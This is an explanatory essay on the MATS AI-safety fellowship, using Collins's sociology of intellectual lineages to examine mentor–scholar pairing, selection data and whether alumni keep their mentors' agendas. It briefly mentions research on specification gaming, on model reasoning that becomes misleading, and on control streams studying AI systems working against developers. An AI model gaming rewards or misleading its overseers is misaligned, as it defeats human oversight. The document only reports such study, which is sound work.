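# MATS and similar mentorship programs as producers of intellectual lineages

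## What is an intellectual lineage, and why might a mentorship program produce one?

MATS is a research fellowship in AI safety, the field that works on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It places newcomers with established researchers, called mentors, for ten to twelve weeks of full-time research in Berkeley or London. MATS used to call the newcomers scholars and now mostly calls them fellows. One mentor, or a few who work together, and their scholars form a stream with its own research direction. Some scholars stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

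An intellectual lineage is a chain of teachers and students, at least three generations long, who pass on a research agenda, a method or a standard of judgment. A research agenda is a set of problems, assumptions and methods that a researcher or group pursues over several projects. The familiar lineages are from philosophy and university science, where a student typically spent years under one teacher. MATS now places about a hundred newcomers at a time with mentors, each for a season. If research traditions do pass from teacher to student, a program of this size could spread some agendas widely and leave others with no one to continue them. This is hard to establish because nearly all the data on MATS come from MATS itself, and the best-studied lineages are from other disciplines in earlier centuries.

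### MATS and similar programs

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS as a trial in the winter of 2021-22, with one researcher, Evan Hubinger, mentoring every participant. MATS stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, where "ML" means machine learning and "alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The organizers still used that name in their call for applications, *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for what was then a two-month program. The next winter's call, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, no longer included "SERI" in the name. The full name has kept changing, and *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey of former scholars, gives it as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

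The head counts below come from the MATS cohort pages *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Winter 2024*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*. The last column is calculated by division.

| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

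MATS announced the 2026 figures before that cohort began, and they are evidently round numbers. MATS has also published a list of 23 mentors for winter 2023-24, which would lower the ratio for that cohort to 2.7. The latest cohort, which runs from September 28 to December 4, 2026, is the first to include tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organizations, according to MATS. The program put its alumni at 527 in the cohort's announcement, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. That is a large number for this field, since MATS's staff estimated in 2024 that only about 500 people worldwide did technical AI safety research.

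Several other programs also pair newcomers with mentors. SPAR is part-time and remote, so students and people with jobs can take part. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, and both Astra and MATS ran in the city in winter 2023-24. The ERA fellowship has focused more on policy. In 2024, about two thirds of its fellows were due to work on governance or technical governance.

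### Randall Collins and the law of small numbers

The fullest account of intellectual lineages is *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), by the American sociologist Randall Collins. He traced the ties among philosophers in Europe, China, India, Japan and the Islamic world over about 2,500 years, including who taught whom, and ranked the philosophers by how much space histories of philosophy give them. Most of the eminent philosophers had eminent teachers or pupils, or belonged to a circle of notable contemporaries, and very few worked alone.

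Collins explains the pattern by a shortage of attention. In a later summary of the theory, *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2002), he argued that thinkers become important when others argue with them, and that a field can follow only a few arguments at once. A creative period needs at least two rival positions, since new ideas take shape against opponents. It typically has three or more, but rarely as many as six. Collins calls this the "law of small numbers". On his blog, he writes that three to six networks link the creative figures of one generation to those of the next, and that when more than six schools thrive together, several fail to recruit and die out in the following generation.

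Arthur Schopenhauer is one of his examples of a thinker the field had no room for. He had studied under Fichte and had good sponsors. But when he lectured in Berlin in 1820, Hegel and the other German Idealists already had the field's attention, and contemporaries took his philosophy for another variant of Fichte's. He found a following only in the 1850s, after a reaction against Hegel had set in.

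An eminent teacher does not guarantee a pupil's success. Famous teachers have many pupils, who start with much the same advantages and compete with one another for a few places. Among the followers of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, Heidegger took most of the fame, although Nicolai Hartmann had been just as promising in the early 1920s. On Collins's account, the teacher gives pupils early contact with the leading figures of the previous generation and with their opponents, which helps them see quickly where the next argument will open up.

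Collins also ties new schools to changes in how intellectuals make a living. Around 1800, German reformers created the modern research university, with salaried posts for people doing original work. The Idealists, who led the reform, promptly split into rival schools because there was now room for several.

MATS pays newcomers to do research, introduces them early to leading researchers, and seats followers of quite different agendas in the same office. Collins's theory, which is based on the history of philosophy, suggests that these conditions favor new chains, but this is an inference rather than a finding about MATS.

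Collins's limit of six schools applies less well to AI safety than the mechanism behind it. In the 2002 essay, he applies the law to philosophy, the social sciences and the humanities, and sets the natural sciences aside as a complicated question. In his book, he says that scientists since about 1600 have settled old disputes quickly and kept their disagreements to the research front. AI safety includes both kinds of work. In summer 2026, MATS offered a stream in agent foundations, which calls for philosophy and proofs, alongside streams that run experiments on language models. MATS sorted its winter 2023-24 mentors into ten agendas. Some of these are probably just specialties that can share the field's attention without trouble. If all ten were schools in Collins's sense, several should be about to disappear.

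Steve Fuller also criticized Collins's method as insufficiently probing, since the winners of philosophy's contests all seem to deserve their victory in the book. Collins began with people whom historians remember, so his chains cannot show how many pupils of great teachers never became notable. Great teachers may also simply attract the best pupils, in which case the teaching explains less of the pupils' success than it appears to. Both doubts apply to MATS, which puts its most successful alumni on its website and turns away most applicants.

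### What a mentor can pass on

People who talk about a researcher's "students" tend to conflate several kinds of inheritance. The most visible is the research agenda. MATS organizes each stream around one, so a scholar works within the mentor's agenda from the first weeks. This is different from agenda retention, which is the degree to which a former scholar's later work stays within that agenda.

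Methods are narrower and easier to transfer. A scholar who has learned to read the internal activations of a neural network can apply the skill to problems that never interested the mentor. Scholars can also learn research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. A list of publications hardly shows this ability, and much of it may be tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words.

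Finally, a mentor can pass on connections and credentials, such as introductions, references, co-authors, and a well-known name on an application. Marius Hobbhahn was a scholar under Hubinger in winter 2022-23 and went on to found Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In a testimonial on *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, a MATS page meant to attract applicants, he says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and the program let them watch one another's work before anyone had to commit. His explanation credits the other scholars more than the mentor.

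A student can inherit one of these things without the rest. Collins points out that Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger both came out of a network of teachers that included the neo-Kantian Heinrich Rickert. Their agendas and methods showed little sign of this shared origin, and by the 1930s Carnap's logical positivists and Heidegger's existential phenomenologists each regarded the other's kind of philosophy as the most meaningless there was. A record of only who studied with whom would still show the two men as closely related. For the same reason, a count of a mentor's scholars shows how many people were exposed to the mentor's agenda, but not how many continued to pursue it.

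### Why the third generation matters

A mentor with only three scholars has the beginnings of an intellectual lineage if one of them becomes a mentor in the same agenda and trains a newcomer. A student may work on the teacher's agenda for an entire career, but unless that student trains someone, the chain ends there, however good the work, so even a mentor with sixty scholars has no lineage if none of them ever supervises anybody.

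Books can pass on parts of a lineage without personal contact. Nietzsche became a follower of Schopenhauer by reading him and never met him. An agenda can reach a later generation in print, and so can a method if the author describes it well. Taste is harder to learn from a book, and a reader can't get a reference letter from an author who has died.

MATS is old enough to have three generations of mentors and scholars. Nina Panickssery was a scholar under Hubinger in summer 2023. She then joined Anthropic, the AI company where Hubinger works, and according to MATS she has since mentored several cohorts of scholars at MATS and SPAR.

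It is less obvious what passed along that chain. In the paper that came out of her time at MATS, Panickssery and her co-authors steer a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs. They compute the vector by averaging the difference in activations between paired examples, one that shows a behavior, such as giving made-up answers, and one that doesn't. Alexander Turner, another MATS mentor, was first author of an earlier paper on steering models with such vectors. MATS lists both papers, and Turner and Hubinger are both authors of the later one. So she may well have got the method from Turner, even though Hubinger was her mentor of record.

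Other scholars have returned as mentors even sooner. Jessica Rumbelow was a scholar in summer 2022, when she and Matthew Watkins documented odd strings of text that made GPT models malfunction. Jesse Hoogland was a scholar the following winter. MATS lists both Rumbelow and Hoogland among its new mentors for winter 2023-24. Hoogland founded a research organization, Timaeus, and developed a research agenda called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. His scholars are a third generation of MATS people, but they are closer to a second generation in developmental interpretability because he developed that agenda himself.

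A generation at MATS can therefore be as short as a year. Collins puts a generation at about thirty-three years, and he counts a school as active only if it reproduces itself for more than one or two generations. Nothing that MATS has started since 2021 is old enough to have passed or failed that test.

### What "mass production" would mean

To mass-produce lineages, a program would need to give each teacher many pupils, follow a fixed format, finish quickly and select pupils centrally. MATS meets some of these conditions but not others.

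The number of scholars per mentor at MATS fell from more than four in summer 2022 to little more than one in summer 2026, as the program added mentors faster than scholars. This trend weakens the comparison to a factory, which fits at most the handful of mentors who take far more scholars than average. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has worked with about 60 scholars, according to MATS. Few professors supervise that many doctoral students in a career. In winter 2023-24 he had ten of the program's 63 scholars. The ratio is also a poor measure of workload where several mentors share a stream, since it counts people who only help with someone else's project as mentors.

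Scholars commit 40 hours a week, submit a research plan around the middle of the program and present their work at a symposium at the end. Most meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS employee who helps scholars plan and get unstuck. MATS sets this overall format, but mentors largely decide what happens within their streams.

The program is short. Ten to twelve weeks at 40 hours a week is 400 to 480 hours of work, whereas a doctorate takes years. Scholars who get an extension have considerably longer, and MATS reports that about 80% of those who applied for one in recent cohorts got it.

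In earlier MATS cohorts, many mentors set their own questions, often difficult ones, and chose among the people who answered them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that the summer 2026 cohort was the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of stream by stream. For the autumn cohort, applicants filled in a general application and, in some tracks, took standardized assessments. Only those who advanced ranked the streams they wanted to join, so mentors now choose from a pool that MATS has already narrowed.

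## How are scholars paired with mentors, and how much time do they get?

MATS's central review rejected about half of all applicants for summer 2026 before most mentors read any applications, so a mentor's possible successors now depend partly on what MATS tests for. During the main program, a scholar typically gets an hour or two a week with the mentor. Scholars who stay for the extension get several more months, with less contact.

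### From application to offer

General applications for MATS's winter 2027 cohort, which begins on January 19, 2027, closed on September 6, 2026. Applicants described their background, named two references, wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words each, and took a 20-minute reasoning test. They also chose one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as theory, policy or biosecurity. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants to write any part of their application with a language model unless a form explicitly permits it.

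In September, applicants who advanced in the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, took one or two standardized assessments of technical skill and research taste. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. In the other tracks, applicants went straight to choosing streams. Applicants can apply to any number of streams within the tracks where they advanced, and they rank the streams by preference. Each stream has its own application questions, and some require a research proposal.

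Mentors get involved only at this stage, reviewing the applications to their streams from October to early November. They often hold interviews or set work tests, and they rank the people they would like to work with. MATS, which also chooses the mentors, then combines the mentors' and applicants' rankings and sends each successful applicant a single offer by mid-November.

The test of research taste is the most surprising part of this process, since newcomers supposedly learn taste partly from a mentor. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process, describes the summer 2026 version, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. Each stream chose whether to use the test, and about 394 of the roughly 600 empirical applicants at the stream stage took it. For winter 2027,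 MATS moved the taste assessment ahead of the choice of streams. A mentor may therefore deserve only part of the credit if a scholar later shows good judgment about research problems.

### When each stream chose for itself

In summer 2025, when streams still reviewed their own applicants, MATS advised that one strong application to a mentor could be worth more than several moderate ones. Streams used different tests and interviews. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* told winter 2026 applicants not to take the lack of an interview as a rejection, because the process was not standardized.

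*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes the old system, as seen by an applicant for summer 2024. Twelve mentors offered the applicant an interview and five accepted them, which was unusually many. The process took the applicant 31 hours. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the applicant concluded that research experience close to a mentor's interests counted for much more than other experience. Afterwards, the mentors sent ranked lists to MATS, which made offers to the people at the top and moved down the lists when someone declined.

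Mentors also differed greatly in selectivity, and in winter 2023-24 MATS reported acceptance rates from 2.6% to 33%, depending on the mentor. Neel Nanda admitted 30 people to a remote training phase that ended in a research sprint, and kept ten, mainly based on their work in the sprint. Few other mentors probably saw so much of their scholars' research before choosing them. Nanda still ran a separate selection process in summer 2026.

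Under the old arrangement, mentors judged for themselves who suited their agenda, but this took up their time, which MATS considered the program's scarcest resource. In February 2026, MATS advertised for a manager to centralize evaluation as far as possible and prepare shortlists for mentors (*Program Talent Manager*, 2026). However, the central review can now reject an unusual applicant whom one mentor would have wanted.

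### What the selection analysis found

*MATS fellow selection*, the overview of an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026, has the most detailed data on the new process. Its author evidently had access to internal records, including five cohorts of applications and mentors' ratings of earlier scholars. It is unclear whether MATS endorses the conclusions.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A large language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the remaining applications against rubrics. About 600 people reached the stage of choosing streams. That figure appears to cover only the empirical track, because another part of the analysis, *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, counts 1,059 applicants at that stage. About 120 people, between 5% and 6% of applicants, received offers. In winter 2023-24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants.

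For the empirical track, the scores went into a composite:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The formula also discounted research skills by how closely an applicant's experience matched the streams they had applied to. Directly relevant experience counted in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%. If all the scores run on the same scale, an applicant with perfect marks but distant experience would lose 0.50 × 0.40, or 20% of the maximum. The discount favors people who are already close to an agenda, so when they stay in that agenda after MATS, some of the continuity comes from before they had their mentor.

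Of the 108 people who accepted an offer, 66 (61%) joined one of their top three streams, including 40 (37%) who joined their first choice. Another 18 joined a stream they had not ranked, often because they had not submitted a ranking.

Applications are much less useful for predicting how well a scholar will do. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data with mentors' ratings for winter 2024-25, summer 2025 and winter 2026. Each rating combined domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. Application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in these ratings, respectively. It summarizes these results as "at most ~25%", although two of the three figures are higher.

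These figures are imprecise because each regression covered only 55 to 67 scholars, and regressions on so few people tend to overstate how well they fit. On the other hand, the sample included only admitted applicants, and the same features might predict more if MATS could also observe how the rejected applicants would have performed.

In three cohorts, scores on CodeSignal's general coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The correlation may be so weak because too many scholars had top marks for the test to tell them apart. In winter 2023-24, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score, compared to 15% of applicants.

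Mentors' ratings are a crude measure. A single factor accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation across their four components, which suggests that mentors mostly record one overall impression. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026, even though MATS had centralized part of the review for the last of these cohorts. The analysis has no ratings for summer 2026, so it cannot show whether full central review picks better scholars.

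The analysis also finds that mentors' preferences vary by type of stream. *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams into families and estimates how each attribute affected an applicant's chance of appearing on a mentor's list. Mentors in the eight interpretability streams put the most weight on mathematics, followed by research skills. A mathematics score one standard deviation higher roughly tripled an applicant's odds of being listed in these streams, other scores being equal. Mentors in thirteen streams on AI control and oversight, which study how to supervise AI systems that may be working against their developers, favored software engineering and soft skills. Mentors in eleven streams that test models for dangerous capabilities slightly favored machine learning engineering and were less likely to list applicants with high soft-skills scores.

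These estimates rest on only 41 to 60 listed applicants per family and exclude Nanda's stream. For control and oversight, the analysis also describes the weight on mathematics as strongly negative in the text but shows a small positive value in the table.

Still, the interpretability result points to a weakness in using one formula for everyone. Mathematics made up just 7% of the composite (0.35 × 0.20), yet it was what interpretability mentors valued most. A gifted mathematician with an otherwise modest record could miss the cutoff and never reach the mentors most likely to want them. The author suggests giving streams a separate advisory score for each family. Because mentors in different families select for different strengths, scholars from two agendas may also differ in ways that don't come from what their mentors taught them.

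### Who chooses the project

Joining a stream settles a scholar's general direction, but not always the project. In winter 2023-24, mentors most commonly "shaped" their scholars' research, while some assigned topics or offered a list. The stream descriptions in MATS's *Autumn 2026* show a similar range. The totals in the table below are the weekly meetings multiplied by that program's ten weeks.

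| Stream | Scheduled meetings | Hours in 10 weeks | Who chooses the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical defenses against pathogens | 30–60 minutes a week | 5–10 | The scholar, from the mentors' shortlist |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | 1 hour a week | 10 | The mentors, who leave tactics to the scholar |
| AI for biosecurity | 30 minutes twice a week | 10 | The scholar, with the mentor's agreement |
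| Alignment Research Center | At least 1 hour a week, sometimes 2–3 | 10–30 | Mentor and scholar together |

The Alignment Research Center is a nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. Its mentors take a scholar's preferences into account, but the project also has to serve the center's research goals.

Scholars are usually matched with a mentor before a project, but in the largest group of mentors, the project determines the pairing. In summer 2026, mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations shared one application for a combined stream called the "megastream", according to MATS. Dozens of researchers pitched projects at the start of the program. Scholars could also pitch their own, and had about a week to try projects out before submitting preferences. From the second week, they worked on assigned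 projects, each with the person who had pitched it as primary mentor. The Anthropic stream used much the same procedure in autumn 2026. A scholar there may arrive without knowing who will mentor them, so their application is weak evidence that they wanted to follow that particular mentor.

### What the mentor, the research manager and other scholars do

The mentor's main job is to guide the research. Mentors meet their scholars, answer questions on Slack, comment on drafts and advise on what to try next, but some get more involved in the details than others. The biosecurity mentor in the table offers strategic direction and says they will not debug code. Arthur Conmy, who ran an interpretability stream in summer 2026, likes to be closely involved in projects and helps with obstacles between meetings.

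MATS introduced research managers after a trial in autumn 2023 with Ethan Perez, one of its mentors. A staff member met each of his scholars every week, asked about progress and bottlenecks, and sent him a report. Perez said the reports provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. MATS had previously offered scholars optional coaching, but the coaches did not usually talk to the mentors. For winter 2023-24, MATS replaced most of that coaching with research management.

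In *About my Job*, a research manager in London describes meeting each scholar for about 30 minutes a week to discuss progress, set goals and prepare for the next meeting with the mentor. The manager spends another hour or so per scholar on follow-up work, such as commenting on drafts and grant applications. Mentors provide most of the research supervision, but the manager also challenges scholars' plans and conclusions, and sometimes gives feedback on the direction of the research. Some managers have co-authored papers they supported, according to *Research Manager* (2026), a MATS job advertisement.

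Managers also hear about problems that scholars can be reluctant to admit to their mentors, whose opinion counts when scholars apply for the extension. In a winter 2023-24 survey, the median scholar estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 10%. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, later cited an average estimate of 18%. He calculated that a manager with about six scholars would then add roughly as much as one extra scholar produces. Scholars can't know what they would have accomplished without a manager, and Filan considered it plausible, but not obvious, that their estimates can be taken at face value.

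Other scholars are colleagues and sometimes substitute mentors. They share offices, meals and housing, and some project teams meet daily without their mentors. In the same survey, 38% of scholars named mentorship as the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the rest named their peers. One scholar whose mentor was not very involved reported getting enough guidance from another scholar, the research manager and conversations with other participants. In a case like that, the official pairing is a poor guide to where the scholar's ideas came from.

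### The hours add up to very little

MATS tells scholars to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor. In 2023, MATS wrote that mentors often had only about one to two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a scholar's research. Over ten to twelve weeks, that comes to 10 to 24 hours, or 2.5% to 5% of a scholar's working time.

The winter 2023-24 survey gives a somewhat higher figure. Scholars estimated that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours and an average of 3.0 hours a week communicating with them, or 20 and 30 hours over that ten-week program. The average exceeds the median because some mentors gave far more time than most. "Communicating" may include messages as well as meetings.

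An hour of contact can also be individual or shared. Conmy spent his weekly hour in a group meeting with his scholars. The agent foundations stream in summer 2026 planned a one-hour individual meeting with each scholar and a two-hour group meeting every week. Over twelve weeks, each scholar would get 12 hours of individual meetings and 24 hours of group meetings.

The London research manager's routine would come to 15 to 18 hours per scholar over a main program, including five or six hours of meetings. That is as much time as many mentors spend, although the manager's account is mostly about the extension and may not be typical. We can't tell from the hours alone whether so little time with a mentor can pass on what a long apprenticeship does.

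### What the extension adds

The extension has grown considerably since 2024. That year, 50 of the 63 scholars from the winter cohort applied to stay on, and MATS accepted 36 (72%). The extension lasted just under four months, from April 1 to July 25. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement and a good research plan, and MATS also considered whether they had secured outside funding.

For summer 2026, MATS advertised that about 75% of all scholars, not just those who apply for an extension, continue for another 6 to 12 months. The share was similar in summer 2025, when 75 of 98 scholars continued for six months, according to MATS. In 2024, only 36 scholars stayed, or 57% of their cohort.

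Extensions add much more time per scholar now that more scholars stay on and they stay longer. The 2024 extension added about nine weeks per scholar, averaged over everyone who started the main program. If scholars extend at the advertised rate, a six-month extension would add almost 20 weeks on the same basis, and a twelve-month extension would add 39. MATS estimates that the extension now makes up about 60% of all the time scholars spend in the program. Only the minority who leave after the main program spend just ten or twelve weeks at MATS.

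Scholars who stay for the extension do not get proportionally more time with their mentors. MATS expects them to be highly autonomous, and in 2024 their mentors usually met with them less often than before the extension. If we assume a mentor gives half an hour a week, six months would add 13 hours and a year would add 26, bringing the total to between 23 and 50 hours.

Scholars in the 2024 extension found research managers more helpful than they had in the main program, largely because their mentors were less engaged. Many had only begun to build momentum by the end of the first ten weeks, and used the extra months to finish experiments and write papers. One of them, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and collaborate with people from other streams. The extension may therefore loosen a scholar's ties to the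 mentor's agenda as well as strengthen them. But scholars need their mentor's endorsement to get the extension, which gives them a reason not to stray too far from that agenda during the main program.

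## Do former scholars keep their mentor's research agenda?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether MATS alumni keep their mentors' research agendas. MATS has asked former scholars about their jobs, publications and contacts, and it counts their papers, but its published results don't compare scholars' topics with their mentors'. The best substitute is the record of individual streams. Alex Turner and Neel Nanda have both published accounts of what their scholars wrote and where some of them went. Both mentors changed direction within a few years, and the former scholars whose research has stayed closest to theirs tend to be those who kept working with them.

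### Staying in the field

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two, or 46%, responded. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one was working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Two other alumni working on capabilities responded too late to be included in the statistics.

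Former scholars can stay in the field without keeping their mentor's agenda. A survey of who stayed would count both Johannes Treutlein and Thomas Larsen, scholars in summer 2022, as successes. According to their profiles on MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, Treutlein co-wrote a paper with his mentor, Evan Hubinger, on the risks of AI systems that make predictions. He then pursued the same questions in a follow-up paper on how to get such systems to predict honestly, and has worked at Anthropic, Hubinger's employer, since 2024. Larsen worked under John Wentworth and later Nate Soares, and continued his research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He then moved from alignment theory to policy, founding an advocacy organization called the Center for AI Policy, and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

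Some of the written answers in the 2024 survey are more informative about agendas than the percentages are. One former scholar was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another had been discussing research with their mentor continuously for almost two years, and a third had a postdoc on topics outside alignment. But MATS chose which answers to print, so we can't use them to estimate how common each outcome is.

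One respondent said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another had gained a better picture of the field from seminars, other scholars, various mentors and people at parties, and found it hard to credit any one of them. Overall, 82% of respondents said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared to 72% for mentorship. If scholars learn this much from each other, their later work could resemble their peers' as much as their mentor's.

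The survey also missed more than half of the alumni, about 85 of 157 judging by the response rate. If all of them had left the field, the share in alignment work would be 36% instead of 78%, and if all had stayed, it would be 90%. Alumni who had left probably had less reason to respond, so the true figure is more likely to be below 78% than above it. A survey about agenda retention could be even more biased, since alumni who still work with their mentors are especially easy for MATS to reach.

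*Where do MATS alumni go?* covers a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, and breaks down 106 of them by cohort. In each cohort, between 83% and 100% of respondents worked at AI safety organizations, but the author warns that successful alumni were more likely to take part. The coding also looks doubtful, because in one group from 2025, 94% supposedly worked at AI safety organizations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily or contain errors. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A good reference helps a scholar get a job on any agenda, so it is weak evidence that scholars keep their mentor's.

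The share of alumni in the field may have fallen slightly. In a call for its summer 2026 program, MATS stated that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. MATS's website now gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. The newer figure adds 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find jobs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that older alumni are leaving.

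### Alex Turner and Team Shard

Turner calls his stream Team Shard, after shard theory, which he helped develop in 2022. According to the theory, training builds up many separate influences on a mind's decisions, called shards, rather than one overall goal. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward, and the values of a person or AI system are the combined effect of its shards.

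In winter 2022-23, scholars in Turner's stream worked on steering vectors, which they tested on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. The method fits shard theory well, since if a behavior comes from a separate influence, you should be able to turn it up or down on its own. But steering also works for people who have no interest in shards. Turner counts the steering paper by Nina Panickssery, Hubinger's scholar, among his own stream's results. A retention study based on official pairings would therefore compare her later work with the wrong mentor's, or at least with that of only one of two relevant mentors.

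Lisa Thiergart, a scholar in winter 2022-23, became a research lead at MIRI. She is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works to protect AI systems from the most capable attackers. Judging by her jobs, she kept neither the topic nor the method of her mentor's research.

By summer 2024, the stream was working on gradient routing. In ordinary training, each example can change any part of a network. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes so that what the network learns from certain examples ends up in a part the researchers have chosen and can later remove. Like steering, it treats a behavior as something researchers can find or put in a particular place inside the network. But steering alters a finished model as it runs, while gradient routing alters how the model learns.

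Alex Cloud was one of that summer's scholars. He became Turner's co-mentor at the start of the next cohort, in winter 2024-25, and the two have run the stream together since. They and scholars in that cohort wrote *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025. Unlearning means removing a capability from a trained model, but the capability often returns after a little more training. The paper's remedy is to train a new model to imitate the one that has unlearned it, which makes the removal harder to undo. Cloud had worked on isolating capabilities as a scholar, so as a mentor he kept nearly the same topic but used a new method.

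Cloud's best-known later paper, *Subliminal Learning*, moved further from his mentor's agenda. The paper, on which he was lead author, showed that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, even from data that seem unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. Neither this paper nor the unlearning paper relies on shard theory. Both deal with what one model acquires by imitating another, but *Subliminal Learning* treats imitation as a way for unwanted traits to get through rather than as a tool for unlearning.

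Turner, Cloud and Cloud's scholars make up three generations, but Turner was still mentoring in the stream when the third arrived, so it is hard to tell what those scholars got from Cloud alone. One of them, Alex Infanger, worked closely with Cloud and wrote that Cloud took his ideas seriously, taught him to design and run experiments efficiently, and changed how he thinks about whether research will have an impact. A scholar from winter 2022-23 had similarly credited Turner with encouraging them to take their own ideas seriously.

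Turner's way of supervising may have passed to Cloud. The stream's style seems to have changed less than anything else it could pass on. Ariana Azarbal, a scholar in summer 2025, learned there to form her own opinions about alignment and test them in experiments. She also discovered a talent for weightlifting, since the team lifted together twice a week that summer. However, all of this comes from testimonials on Turner's recruiting page, and former scholars of many other good mentors would probably write much the same.

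The stream's topics have kept changing. In summer 2025, Azarbal and others worked on specification gaming, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Another recent paper is about how training a model only on its final answers can still make its written reasoning misleading. Scholars still get a Team Shard T-shirt, but none of the papers Turner lists has shard theory in its title.

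Turner's list of successful alumni also includes Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who joined Anthropic, Luke Marks, who joined Redwood Research, and several people who went on to Anthropic's fellowship. These organizations work on many problems, so an employer's name doesn't show whether a former scholar still works on anything from the stream. The list leaves out alumni who did less well or left the field, and without them we can't calculate a retention rate.

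### When Neel Nanda changed his mind

Nanda's stream is much larger than Turner's and has always been about interpretability. In August 2025, Nanda wrote in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Seven out of 50 is 14%, which may be the closest thing to a published retention rate for any MATS stream. The real share in interpretability is almost certainly higher, because this count leaves out universities, nonprofits and independent researchers. It also doesn't show which kind of interpretability the seven pursue, which matters because Nanda's own views on that have changed.

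For several years, the ambitious goal in this area was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In 2024, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of its time on one tool for this, the sparse autoencoder. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, most of which mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to something a person could recognize.

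Two of Nanda's scholars, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, tested whether these features were useful in practice. They assembled 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the answer from the model's activations. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary methods and recorded its score on new examples. They then repeated the process with sparse autoencoder probes added to the options, so any rise in the score would show what the autoencoders contributed.

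Probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not consistently improve results, even in difficult conditions where Kantamneni and Engels had expected them to. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they report that apparent successes kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline. The SAE probes initially won in only 2.2% of cases. This rose to 19.6% when the probes could draw on every word of a text instead of just the end, then fell to 8.7% when an ordinary probe was given the same advantage. Kantamneni and Engels admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". The published paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), still allows that SAEs may be useful for other tasks.

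Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders because of this result "and parallel work". Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both studies, so the parallel work may well include the scholars' study. If so, Kantamneni and Engels helped persuade their mentor to give up part of his agenda.

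According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. In late 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained their team's new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommended starting from a safety problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. They do not think this still counts as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, but they expect researchers' existing skills, tools and tastes to carry over.

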